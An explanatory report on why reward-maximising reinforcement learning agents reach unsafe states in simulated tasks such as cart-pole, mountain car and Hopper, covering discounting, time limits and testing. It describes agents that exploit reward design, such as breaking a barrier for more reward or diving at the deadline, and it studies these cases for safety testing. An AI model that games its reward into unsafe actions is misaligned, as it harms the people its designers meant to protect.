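# Why reward-maximising agents reach unsafe states in simulated control tasks

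## Background: return, episodes and the two benchmark tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. A designer chooses the reward, usually as a short formula that approximates what they want. The agent can reach states that the designer considers unsafe, such as a fall or a collision, either because the behaviour with the highest total reward passes through them or because the agent has not learned well enough to avoid them. Researchers often study this problem in simulated control tasks, where a crash does no physical damage. If the task is small enough, they can also work out on paper which behaviour the reward favours. Cart-pole and mountain car are two of the oldest and smallest of these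 tasks.

### Cart-pole as a Markov decision process

In cart-pole, a cart runs along a frictionless track and carries a pole on an unpowered hinge. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) described the version that the benchmark follows and trained a system of two simple adaptive elements to solve it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents the open-source library in which researchers now commonly run the task, a maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. The current rules are on the *Cart Pole* page of the library's documentation, published by the Farama Foundation.

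The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward. In cart-pole, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and must take one of them at every step. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In cart-pole, the laws of mechanics fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is at the start of each episode, when the simulator sets each of the four state variables to a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The reward is +1 for every step, including the step on which the pole falls.

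A state is "Markov" if, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Cart-pole would fail this condition if the agent received only the cart's position and the pole's angle, because a pole tilted at three degrees could be rising or falling.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. For example, "push towards the side the pole leans to" is a policy for cart-pole. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to an end. A cart-pole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise, it ends after 500 steps in the current version of the task and after 200 in the original. The ranges listed for the observations are twice as wide, at 24 degrees and 4.8 units,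 but the agent never acts beyond the limits that end the episode.

### Return and the discount factor

The next reward alone is a poor guide to action. In cart-pole it is +1 whichever way the agent pushes, so good and bad policies differ only in how many such rewards they go on to collect. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually weighted less:

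Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, so the return of a cart-pole episode is the number of steps it lasted. The maximum return is then 500, and the Farama Foundation sets the threshold for a good result at 475. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so all cart-pole policies have the same return.

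Values of γ close to 1 are common in practice, and small differences among them matter a lot. With γ = 0.99, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward keeps about half its weight after 69 steps and about 37% after 100. The length of a step depends on the simulator. In cart-pole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 100 steps are two seconds of balancing.

| Discount factor | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 500 steps | Return from +1 per step for ever |
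|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 |

The last column follows from the sum of a geometric series, 1/(1 − γ). This is why people loosely describe γ = 0.99 as a horizon of about 100 steps, where the horizon is how far ahead rewards count. Discounting makes the horizon gradual, because distant rewards shrink but never reach zero, whereas a step limit makes it sharp. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) write the return for a task with a limit of T steps as the same discounted sum of rewards, cut off after the reward at step T. That sum is always finite, so γ can equal 1. Without a step limit, a γ below 1 keeps the return from growing without bound. Many practitioners use both a step limit and a γ of about 0.99, which gives extra weight to early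 rewards.

Cart-pole also has an optional second reward, which reproduces an earlier implementation by Sutton and Barto. The agent receives 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step that ends the episode by failure. If the pole falls on step K, the return from the start is −γ^(K − 1). With γ = 0.99, a fall on step 50 gives about −0.61 and a fall on step 200 about −0.14, so a later fall gives a higher return. With γ = 1, both give exactly −1, and the agent can only do better by lasting until the step limit. Unlike the default reward, this one needs discounting to make a later fall preferable to an earlier one.

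### Value, Q-value and deep Q-learning

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The Q-value adds one choice to this: it is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return that the task allows. Its Q-values satisfy an identity called the Bellman equation:

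Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected value (E) of the immediate reward r plus the discounted Q-value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Suppose that cart-pole had no step limit and that γ = 0.99. A state from which the agent can balance the pole forever is then worth 100, which satisfies the equation because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A push that tips the pole past 12 degrees has a Q-value of 1, because it earns +1 and ends the episode. If the pole will fall on the fifth step from now whatever the agent does, the state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9.

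An agent with the right Q-values acts optimally by choosing the action with the largest one. Cart-pole's states are continuous, so no table can hold a separate entry for each, and learning programs approximate the Q-values instead. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to seven video games. Each update draws past transitions at random from a memory and moves the network's estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the network's current estimate of the best next action's value, discounted. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring.

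Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and left it there, so even late in training about one choice in ten was random. A learning agent's behaviour therefore depends on more than the reward, because some of its actions are exploratory and its Q-values are estimates that can rank actions wrongly. Learning error is the gap between an agent's learned policy and the optimal policy for its reward.

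### Termination and time limits

A cart-pole episode can end because the pole falls or because the step limit is reached. Towers and colleagues call the first case termination, which means that the episode ends because of the state reached, whether that state is a failure or a success. They call the second case truncation. The time limit ends the episode at step 500 even if the pole is perfectly upright.

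A learning algorithm has to treat termination and truncation differently. After termination no further rewards are available, so the future value is 0. After truncation at a time limit, the agent could have gone on collecting rewards, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last state's value instead. For a well-balanced pole at step 500 with γ = 0.99, the Q-value of the last push is 1 if the end is treated as a termination and about 100 if it is treated as a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly those laps, and it loses no reward if the car would crash just after the finish. If crossing the line is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, and it earns somewhat less reward within those laps as a result.

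The correct treatment depends on the task the designer has in mind, as Pardo and colleagues explain in detail. Some tasks last for a fixed time, so the limit is part of the environment and the time remaining belongs in the state. The four numbers of cart-pole leave it out, so the agent cannot distinguish an upright pole with 490 steps to go from one with 10 to go, even though with γ = 0.99 the first is worth about 99 and the second about 9.6. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a similar pendulum task with a limit of 1,000 steps. An agent that received the remaining time as an extra input learned how the value declines towards the end, while an agent without it slowly settled on a single average value.

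In other tasks the limit is only a training device. Frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations, but the designer wants a policy that would keep working indefinitely. The remedy here is to leave the clock out of the state and to carry on estimating future rewards at the cut-off, a method that Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. (Bootstrapping means using an existing estimate in place of rewards not yet seen.)

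One of their experiments shows how much the treatment of the time limit affects the policy an agent learns. Three agents were given the same small grid, with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of −1, standing still gave 0, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The agent that knew the remaining time walked to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the more rewarding goal, as it should if the time limit is not part of the task itself. The standard agent, which treated the time limit as a termination and did not know the remaining time, always headed for the nearest goal, even from cells more than three steps away. Its policy was not optimal for the task with the time limit or without it.

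### Mountain car

Moore (1990), in *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, a Cambridge dissertation on robots that learn from data gathered through their own sensors, introduced the second task. A car stands at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. The state is two numbers, the car's position x and its velocity v, and the agent has three actions: accelerate to the left (a = 0), do nothing (a = 1) or accelerate to the right (a = 2). The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the equations of motion for the standard version:

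vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.001 (aₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

The first term added to the velocity is the engine's push and the second is the pull of gravity. The simulator keeps the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07 and the position between −1.2 and 0.6. Each episode starts with the car at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. The floor of the valley is at x ≈ −0.52, where the cosine is zero, so gravity does not pull the car either way.

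The engine is too weak for a direct climb. Its push is at most 0.001, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope is 0.0025, so on the right-hand side the engine can hold the car against gravity only up to about x = −0.39. If the car starts at rest at −0.5 and accelerates right the whole time, it gets a little past that point, to about −0.27, and then rolls back. To reach the flag, the agent must first drive away from it up the left slope, then gather speed on the way down. It may have to swing back and forth more than once.

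In mountain car, the reward is −1 on every step. The episode terminates when the car reaches x = 0.5, and otherwise a time limit stops it after 200 steps. Without discounting, a car that arrives on step 120 has a return of −120 and a car that never arrives has a return of −200. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about −70 and −87. Termination stops the negative rewards, so the agent does best to reach it quickly, whereas under cart-pole's default reward the agent does best to postpone termination because it stops positive rewards.

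Until the car first reaches the flag, every episode earns −200, so the rewards don't distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. Towers and colleagues single out mountain car among the library's simple control problems as often hard to solve without a deliberate method of exploration. An agent may therefore fail at the task even with a good reward, because it has never discovered which behaviour earns more.

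The left edge of the track, at x = −1.2, is a wall. A car that hits it loses all its velocity, and the episode continues with the usual reward of −1 per step. The standard rules add no penalty for the collision, but experimenters have built versions of both tasks with a border that counts as unsafe.

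## What counts as an unsafe state, and how a violation differs from a low score

In standard mountain car, a car that hits the left-hand wall only loses its speed. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to predict an agent's violations while it runs, treats the same wall as a place where the car could be damaged and ends the episode there. The valley and the engine are unchanged, so the wall is unsafe only because the experimenters added a safety requirement.

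### Unsafe and irrecoverable states

An unsafe state breaks at least one stated safety requirement, whatever its reward. A safety violation occurs when the agent enters an unsafe state, and an episode that contains a violation is an unsafe episode. For example, if a car must not touch another vehicle, every state in which the two touch is unsafe, and the violation occurs when they make contact.

A violation often ends the episode, but not always. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) use the narrower term "error state" for a state that ends the agent's control with damage or injury. A car that drives past a stop sign without stopping has also broken a requirement, but it keeps going and may do the same at the next junction. A tester can't tell from the car's position and speed just past the junction whether it stopped. Either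 the state has to include a record of the stop, or the tester has to examine the whole journey. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing simulated robot arms, records each step of a run and checks the whole record against a set of safety rules.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The paper uses "unsafe" for both violations and irrecoverable states. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time.

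Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it starts braking within a quarter of a second. If it starts braking when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, it hits them about 1.4 seconds later, at about 9 metres per second.

The collision is the violation, but the decisive mistake was to keep going past the 25-metre mark, before anything unsafe had happened. For the last 1.4 seconds the car brakes as hard as it can, which is the best action left, so looking only at those final actions would not reveal the mistake.

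An agent that plans ahead can avoid this trap if it looks far enough. Thomas and colleagues point out that the car never has to look further ahead than the time it needs to stop, which is 2.5 seconds in the example above. More generally, they assume that any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. This assumption is reasonable for a car or a falling robot, but less helpful for a spacecraft that has too little fuel to land and can hover for a long time before it crashes. The engineer has to list the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones, because finding those requires knowledge of how the system moves, such as the car's braking distance.

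If chance affects what happens next, "every sequence of actions" is too strict a condition. Thomas and colleagues therefore sketch a probabilistic version, in which a state is p-irrecoverable if even the safest policy has a probability of at least p of reaching an unsafe state. On an icy road where the hardest braking fails three times in ten, the state is 0.3-irrecoverable. García and Fernández use a related measure from earlier work, the risk of a state under one particular policy. The difference between that risk and the safest policy's risk is the avoidable part. If a policy hits the pedestrian five times in ten from that icy state, better actions would have prevented two of those five collisions.

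### Functional faults and reward faults

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give separate names to an unsafe episode and a low-scoring one. An episode has a functional fault if it contains an unsafe state, regardless of the reward. It has a reward fault if its total reward is no higher than a threshold that the tester has chosen. Their examples are a driverless car that does not stop at a stop sign and one that reaches its destination an hour late. An episode can have either fault, both or neither:

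| | Return above the threshold | Return at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe state | The car stops at every sign and arrives on time: no fault | The car stops at every sign but arrives an hour late: reward fault |
| At least one unsafe state | The car skips the stop signs and arrives early: functional fault | The car skips a stop sign and still arrives an hour late: both faults |

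A car that ignores stop signs can score higher than one that obeys them. Suppose the reward is −1 for every second until arrival, and the route has ten stop signs, each of which takes five seconds to obey. Ignoring the signs then raises the return by 50, so anyone who ranked the two cars by return would choose the unsafe one. In the doctoral thesis *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) adds that this tension between reward and safety makes functional faults harder to detect, especially in well-trained agents, which seldom fail.

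Zolfagharian and colleagues also describe a car that cruises on a highway for ten seconds. At each step it receives +1 for travelling above 60 miles per hour and −1 for travelling below, and a collision ends the episode. If the ten seconds contain 100 steps and the passing threshold is a return of 80, a car that stays above 60 miles per hour and crashes on step 90 passes with a return of 90. A car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout, without hitting anything, fails with a return of −100. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a car that crashes on the last step has the same return as one that never crashes.

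A return above a given threshold shows that an episode was safe only if every unsafe episode scores below that threshold. Someone has to establish this separately for each task and reward, because the score alone does not show it. A penalty for violations can help, but Zolfagharian and colleagues note that an unsafe episode may still have an acceptable total after the penalty. The size of the penalty needed has to be calculated separately.

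Average scores are even less informative, since a few unsafe episodes barely change them. One trained cart-pole agent in the *SMARLA* study averaged 193 out of a possible 200, yet 215 of its 2,200 sampled episodes were unsafe.

Completing a task does not prove that a robot behaved safely. Tian and colleagues disturbed simulated robot arms by, for example, delaying the commands to one arm or making it release an object before the receiver was ready. In 82 runs, the robot completed its task despite a violation. The policies had learned by copying demonstrations, not from rewards, so the result is evidence about how to test for safety rather than about reward maximisation.

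### Four sources of violations

A violation shows that the agent reached an unsafe state, but not why, and each possible cause needs a different test. The reward may favour the violation, so that even the optimal policy enters the unsafe state. The agent may also have learned imperfectly, been exploring at random, or been running in conditions that differ from those of its training.

The reward favours a violation when a policy that enters unsafe states can earn a higher return than every policy that avoids them. If a car loses a point for every second on the road and nothing for running a stop sign, the optimal policy ignores the signs, and more training only makes the agent ignore them more reliably. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing trained agents, gives the example of a simulated spacecraft that hits the ground at high speed because its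 reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Both examples are illustrations, not experimental results.

In a small task, one can calculate the two returns and compare them. In a larger one, the practical test is to compare the agent's return with that of the best known safe policy. If the safe policy's return is higher, the agent's policy is not optimal, so success at maximising the reward cannot explain its violations. The reward may still be at fault, because an unsafe policy with an even higher return could exist. If the agent scores higher than every known safe policy, the reward is the most likely cause, although an undiscovered safe policy might score higher still.

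Some violations come from learning error, meaning that the agent enters unsafe states the optimal policy would avoid. To test for this, one can train the agent for longer and count its violations with exploration switched off. Violations from learning error should become rarer as the return approaches its maximum, while those that the reward favours should persist or become more common. Persistent violations do not prove that the reward is the cause, however, because training can also stall, as it does when a mountain car agent never finds the flag.

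Stronger evidence that a failure was avoidable comes from another policy that succeeds from the same starting state. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested a well-trained cart-pole agent from 100,000 random starting states, and it failed from 226. They also published a second agent to verify that those 226 starts were solvable. Balancing until the step limit earns the maximum return, so in each case the first agent had missed a higher-scoring policy, and its failure was due to learning error. The failure rate is a poor estimate for trained agents in general, because Lin and colleagues kept only agents that failed at least once and fewer than 500 times.

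Exploration can cause a violation even when the agent's policy is safe, because a random action can carry it into a state that the policy would avoid. Freezing the policy and running it without random actions shows whether the policy itself is unsafe. García and Fernández trained an agent to park a simulated car without hitting the walls or an obstacle, and varied the random noise added to its steering for exploration. With no noise or a small amount, the car had no collisions in 500 attempts. With a hundred times that small amount, the agent earned the highest total reward of any setting but had about 79 collisions. A further tenfold increase in noise led to many more collisions and a lower reward.

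Noise may not explain all of those 79 collisions. While exploring, the agent also found shorter routes, one of which passed closer to the obstacle and so left less room for error. Running the finished policy without noise would separate the effect of the route from that of the random steering.

A safe policy can become unsafe when conditions change, even if the policy itself stays the same. In the parking task, the simulator slightly disturbed the steering whether or not the agent was exploring. When García and Fernández tripled this disturbance and switched exploration off, a policy that had parked without a collision hit the wall repeatedly. Gross and colleagues suggest that sloping ground or different gravity could have a similar effect on a spacecraft that lands well in ideal conditions. Running the same frozen policy in the old and new conditions tests for this effect. If the violations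 occur only in the new conditions, the change caused them. Retraining the agent in the new conditions can then show whether the reward favours violations there too.

Maximising the reward causes a violation only when the violation earns more reward than avoiding it. In other cases, the violation happens because the agent has failed to find the highest-reward policy for its situation, is departing from that policy to explore, or has learned a policy for different conditions.

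An agent can score well and crash often even when the reward doesn't favour crashing. García and Fernández also tried a method that weighs the return against the estimated probability of a collision. At the setting they label "value maximization", the parking agent scored higher than at the method's other settings but kept crashing into the wall. Their own algorithm, at a moderate noise setting, collected at least as much reward without any collisions. The reward also gives the agent little reason to crash, since it loses a point and the attempt ends if it collides, while parking earns up to ten points. The reward totals come from training runs, not finished policies, but learning error and exploration explain the crashes better than the reward does.

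### Who decides what is unsafe

These definitions are hard to apply to cart-pole, where the episode ends in the same way whether the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues count only the cart's departure as a violation, because it could cause damage, and treat a fallen pole as a normal end to an episode. García and Fernández count both as failures, as do Lin and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues count it as a violation when a simulated walking robot falls over, which is much the same event as a pole tipping over.

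Nothing in the simulator breaks, so settling the disagreement depends on what the cart and pole represent. A falling pole is harmless if it is a stick in a laboratory and dangerous if it represents a load above someone's head. The designer has to decide which endings are unsafe, and that decision affects how well the return measures safety. If both endings are unsafe, any return below 500 means that a violation occurred, and a return of 500 means that none did, unless the failure came on step 500 itself. If only the cart's departure is unsafe, a return of 150 could come from a harmless fall or from a violation.

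The decision also affects which states are irrecoverable. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a cart near the right-hand limit with its pole leaning sharply to the right. To catch the pole, the agent has to push right, which takes the cart over the limit. If crossing the limit and dropping the pole are both unsafe, the state is irrecoverable. If only crossing the limit is unsafe, the agent may still avoid a violation by pushing left and letting the pole fall. The default reward does not distinguish between these endings, and the agent scores higher with whichever comes later.

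Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer supplies the list of unsafe states in advance. Their examples include a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. If the engineer leaves out a hazard, the agent receives no penalty for it and the tests do not count it, so the agent can do harm without any recorded violations. A program that learns to predict violations from labelled episodes will also treat the hazard as safe.

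In the highway example, a collision is the only unsafe state. A car that weaves through traffic at 120 miles per hour without hitting anything therefore has no functional fault, and it earns the maximum reward. A rule about speed or following distance would classify the same drive as unsafe without changing the car's behaviour or return.

An incomplete list of unsafe states can also make an agent more dangerous while reducing its recorded violations. Suppose a falling pole can injure someone, but the list includes only the track limit. An agent that drops the pole to stay on the track will have fewer recorded violations and may cause more injuries. Tian and colleagues rely less on a single designer by drawing their catalogue of robot faults from published safety research, but the catalogue still omits any hazard that nobody has written about.

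## When a longer horizon makes an unsafe state attractive, and when it deters

With a list of unsafe states, a tester can count violations. Whether the reward favours those violations is a separate matter, and it depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. One argument concludes that a far-sighted agent will sooner or later accept any violation:

1. The return adds up everything that happens on a single scale.
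2. An unsafe state therefore has a finite price.
3. The rewards that an agent gains by taking risks accumulate.
4. A large enough total gain therefore outweighs the price.

A longer horizon makes unsafe states more attractive in some tasks but deters the agent from them in others, because a violation can make it lose all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

### Testing the premises

Standard reinforcement learning, by definition, values all outcomes on a single scale. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper on very general learning agents, traces this to Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Researchers have debated the hypothesis at length, but an agent that maximises return uses a single scale whether or not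 the hypothesis holds for every goal. Safety is left off that scale only if the designer keeps it separate from the reward.

The loss from entering an unsafe state is finite as long as individual rewards are bounded and either γ is below 1 or a time limit ends the episode. This loss consists of the penalty, if the designer has set one, and any future reward that the agent misses because of the violation. The penalty is fixed, but the missed reward can grow with the horizon, as can the gain from entering the unsafe state. For example, if every step earns +1 and a violation ends the episode, the missed reward is worth about 100 at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

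If every risky step brings the same gain and the same chance of the same penalty, doubling the number of steps doubles both the total gain and the expected total penalty, so a longer horizon does not change which is larger. When the agent is penalised only once and benefits from then on, a longer horizon increases the gain but not the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.8 per step, and could reach a route that earns 1 per step by breaking through a barrier, for a one-off penalty of 100. Without discounting, the extra 0.2 per step adds up to the penalty after 500 steps. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, the extra reward is worth 0.2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. The optimal robot therefore leaves the barrier alone at γ = 0.99 and breaks it at γ = 0.999.

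A longer horizon can make a safety violation attractive only if the violation brings a gain at some point. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call a safety constraint "loose" if the policy with the highest return obeys it and "tight" if that policy breaks it. They class avoiding falls as a loose constraint for simulated walking robots, because a robot that has to move forward fast gains nothing by falling. Avoiding lava that lies between the start and the goal is a tight constraint, because the direct path crosses the lava.

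The gain also has to outweigh the loss on average. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human data, includes a task with a shortcut that leads with equal probability to a goal worth 1 or to a state worth −100. A longer path always reaches the goal. The true reward favours the longer path, so an agent that takes the shortcut does so because of a learning error. One algorithm did badly on this task because it infers the reward as if the person demonstrating could choose where the shortcut leads.

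### A slow action and a fast one

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on what happens after a violation. Its figures, like those for the barrier, were calculated for this report and are not experimental results.

At every step, an agent chooses between a slow action and a fast one. The slow action earns 0.8 and is always safe. The fast action earns 1 but has a 0.001 chance of causing a violation. Suppose first that a violation ends the episode and carries no penalty.

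An agent that always chooses the slow action has a return of 0.8/(1 − γ). If it always chooses the fast action, it continues past each step with probability 0.999, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.999γ). The constant chance of termination works like extra discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) makes the same connection for agents that an outside observer can stop.

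| Discount factor | Return, always slow | Return, always fast | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 9.9 | Fast |
| 0.99 | 80 | 91 | Fast |
| 0.996 | 200 | 200 | About equal |
| 0.999 | 800 | 500 | Slow |
| 0.9999 | 8,000 | 909 | Slow |

The fast action gains 0.2 now and has a 0.001 chance of losing all future reward. It is optimal as long as the discounted value of that reward is below 0.2/0.001 = 200. Under the slow action, the value reaches 200 at γ ≈ 0.996, where the optimal policy switches. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the slow, safe action optimal without changing the reward.

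Now suppose a violation carries a penalty of 100 and the episode continues. The fast action earns 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.9 per step on average, more than the slow action's 0.8, so it is better at every discount factor and time limit. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, it returns 900 on average against 800 for the slow action, and the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Over 10,000 steps, the agent commits ten violations on average. The longer horizon leaves the fast action optimal but gives the agent more occasions to cause harm. Only a penalty above 200 would make the slow action optimal here. A later section covers how to set penalties in general.

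Some tasks lie between these two cases. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a passenger who may take over from a driverless car. The ride continues after a mistake, but each one makes the passenger more likely to intervene and end it early. The agent again has future reward to lose, so the horizon affects its choice.

Designers use the loss of future reward as a deterrent. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements, ends the episode when a character's torso touches the ground and gives zero reward for the remaining time. *CaT* (2024), a training method for legged robots, uses a milder version in which a violation cuts off future rewards with some probability, but the simulation continues. If that probability were one half in the slow-and-fast example, the expected loss from a violation at γ = 0.999 would be half of 800, or 400. This is still more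 than 200, so the slow action would remain optimal.

The deterrent can also be too strong for an agent that is still learning. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a walking robot's policy, when trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams, tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. This is probably because a robot without the necessary skill falls on most attempts, so stopping earns it more reward at first. A policy that crossed reliably might earn even more, but the robot will not discover it by standing still. The paper's remedy is a bonus for moving forward at roughly the commanded speed.

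All of these calculations assume that the agent knows the risk. With a 0.001 chance per step, 37% of agents that took the fast action 1,000 times would see no violation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that lives only once. As long as the agent survives, its estimate of the risk on its current path falls towards zero, even if the true risk is constant, because only its own death would be evidence of danger. An agent in a simulator, by contrast, can learn from violations in earlier episodes.

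### Risk near the end of an episode

With a time limit, the agent has less future reward to lose as the end approaches. Suppose the slow-and-fast task lasts 1,000 steps without discounting, a violation ends it without a penalty, and the agent knows how many steps are left. On the last step there is no future reward to lose, so the fast action is better. It is also better on earlier steps, unless the reward still to come is worth more than 200.

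The expected return from taking the fast action for all of the last n steps is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), which passes 200 between n = 223 and n = 224. The optimal policy is therefore to take the slow action for the first 776 steps and the fast one for the last 224. Its expected return is about 822, compared with 800 for an agent that is always slow and 632 for one that is always fast. The optimal policy thus gains 22 over always being slow, but has a 20% chance of a violation.

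Once the time limit exceeds 224 steps, raising it further does not lengthen the risky phase. With 10,000 steps, the optimal agent takes the fast action only in the last 224, and its chance of a violation in the episode is still 20%. With a limit of 224 steps or fewer, it takes the fast action throughout. If a designer split the same 10,000 steps into 100 episodes of 100 steps, the optimal agent would therefore cause between nine and ten violations in total, on average.

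Avoiding a fall may barely restrict an agent for most of an episode, but diving forward can earn it more reward in the last few steps before a time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They gave it 300 steps and told it how much time was left. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the time limit, which the paper calls a "photo finish". By then the robot was in effect unable to recover, but it would have fallen only after the episode ended, so the fall did not reduce the return. An agent that was not told the remaining time did not learn this dive.

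In Pardo and colleagues' "Queue of Cars" task, a deadline can make a collision worth risking. A car in a slow queue earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. At each step, staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving up one place and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit with two steps left. By this report's own calculation, without discounting, the best strategy is to wait for one step and then overtake if still in the queue. This gives a 90% chance of reaching the exit in time, compared with 88% for overtaking on both steps if needed. On the last step, overtaking gives an 80% chance, compared with 50% for waiting. Pardo and colleagues found that a trained agent with access to the clock adapted its overtaking to the time and distance left, while agents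 without it learned various fixed strategies that were not optimal.

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) give a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target, and the main reward depends on how close it is near the end. If the reward covers too short a period, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode then resets, but a real robot would crash. Rudin and colleagues therefore reward the robot's position over the whole final second, so that it has to arrive and stand still.

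If the real task has no deadline, partial-episode bootstrapping removes the incentive for a last-minute risk, because the agent still counts estimated future reward when an episode is cut off. Pardo and colleagues used this method to train a Hopper agent in 200-step episodes, and the agent could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. But the method does not correct a discount factor that is too low. In the slow-and-fast task, an optimal agent with bootstrapping would always choose the slow action if γ = 0.999 and always choose the fast action if γ = 0.99.

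### When every step costs reward

So far, the agent has earned positive reward by staying in the episode. Suppose a designer subtracts 2 from every reward in the slow-and-fast task, so that the slow action earns −1.2 and the fast action −1. A violation still ends the episode without a penalty. The fast action still earns 0.2 more than the slow one, but it is now better at every horizon. At γ = 0.99, the returns are −120 for always slow and −91 for always fast. At γ = 0.999, they are −1,200 and −500. A violation now benefits the agent because it stops the losses, and the benefit grows with the horizon.

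Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the optimal policy here because the agent can influence when the episode ends. If every episode lasted the same number of steps, the subtraction would lower all returns equally and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Martin and colleagues show that ending an episode has the same value as moving to a state that earns 0 forever. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids an action leading to certain death if its rewards are non-negative, and takes that action if its rewards are negative. The proof assumes that some alternative has a value other than zero. Shifting all rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

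A penalty deters an agent from an unsafe exit only if taking the exit loses more reward than carrying on. If each step gives a reward of −1 and an exit with a penalty of 60 is five steps away, taking the exit returns −65 without discounting. An optimal agent therefore walks to a goal 50 steps away, for a return of −50, but takes the exit if the goal is 100 steps away. Discounting limits the total loss from a long route. At γ = 0.9, even an endless route loses no more than 10, so the agent avoids the exit. The next section examines mountain car, which also gives −1 per step, with unsafe exits.

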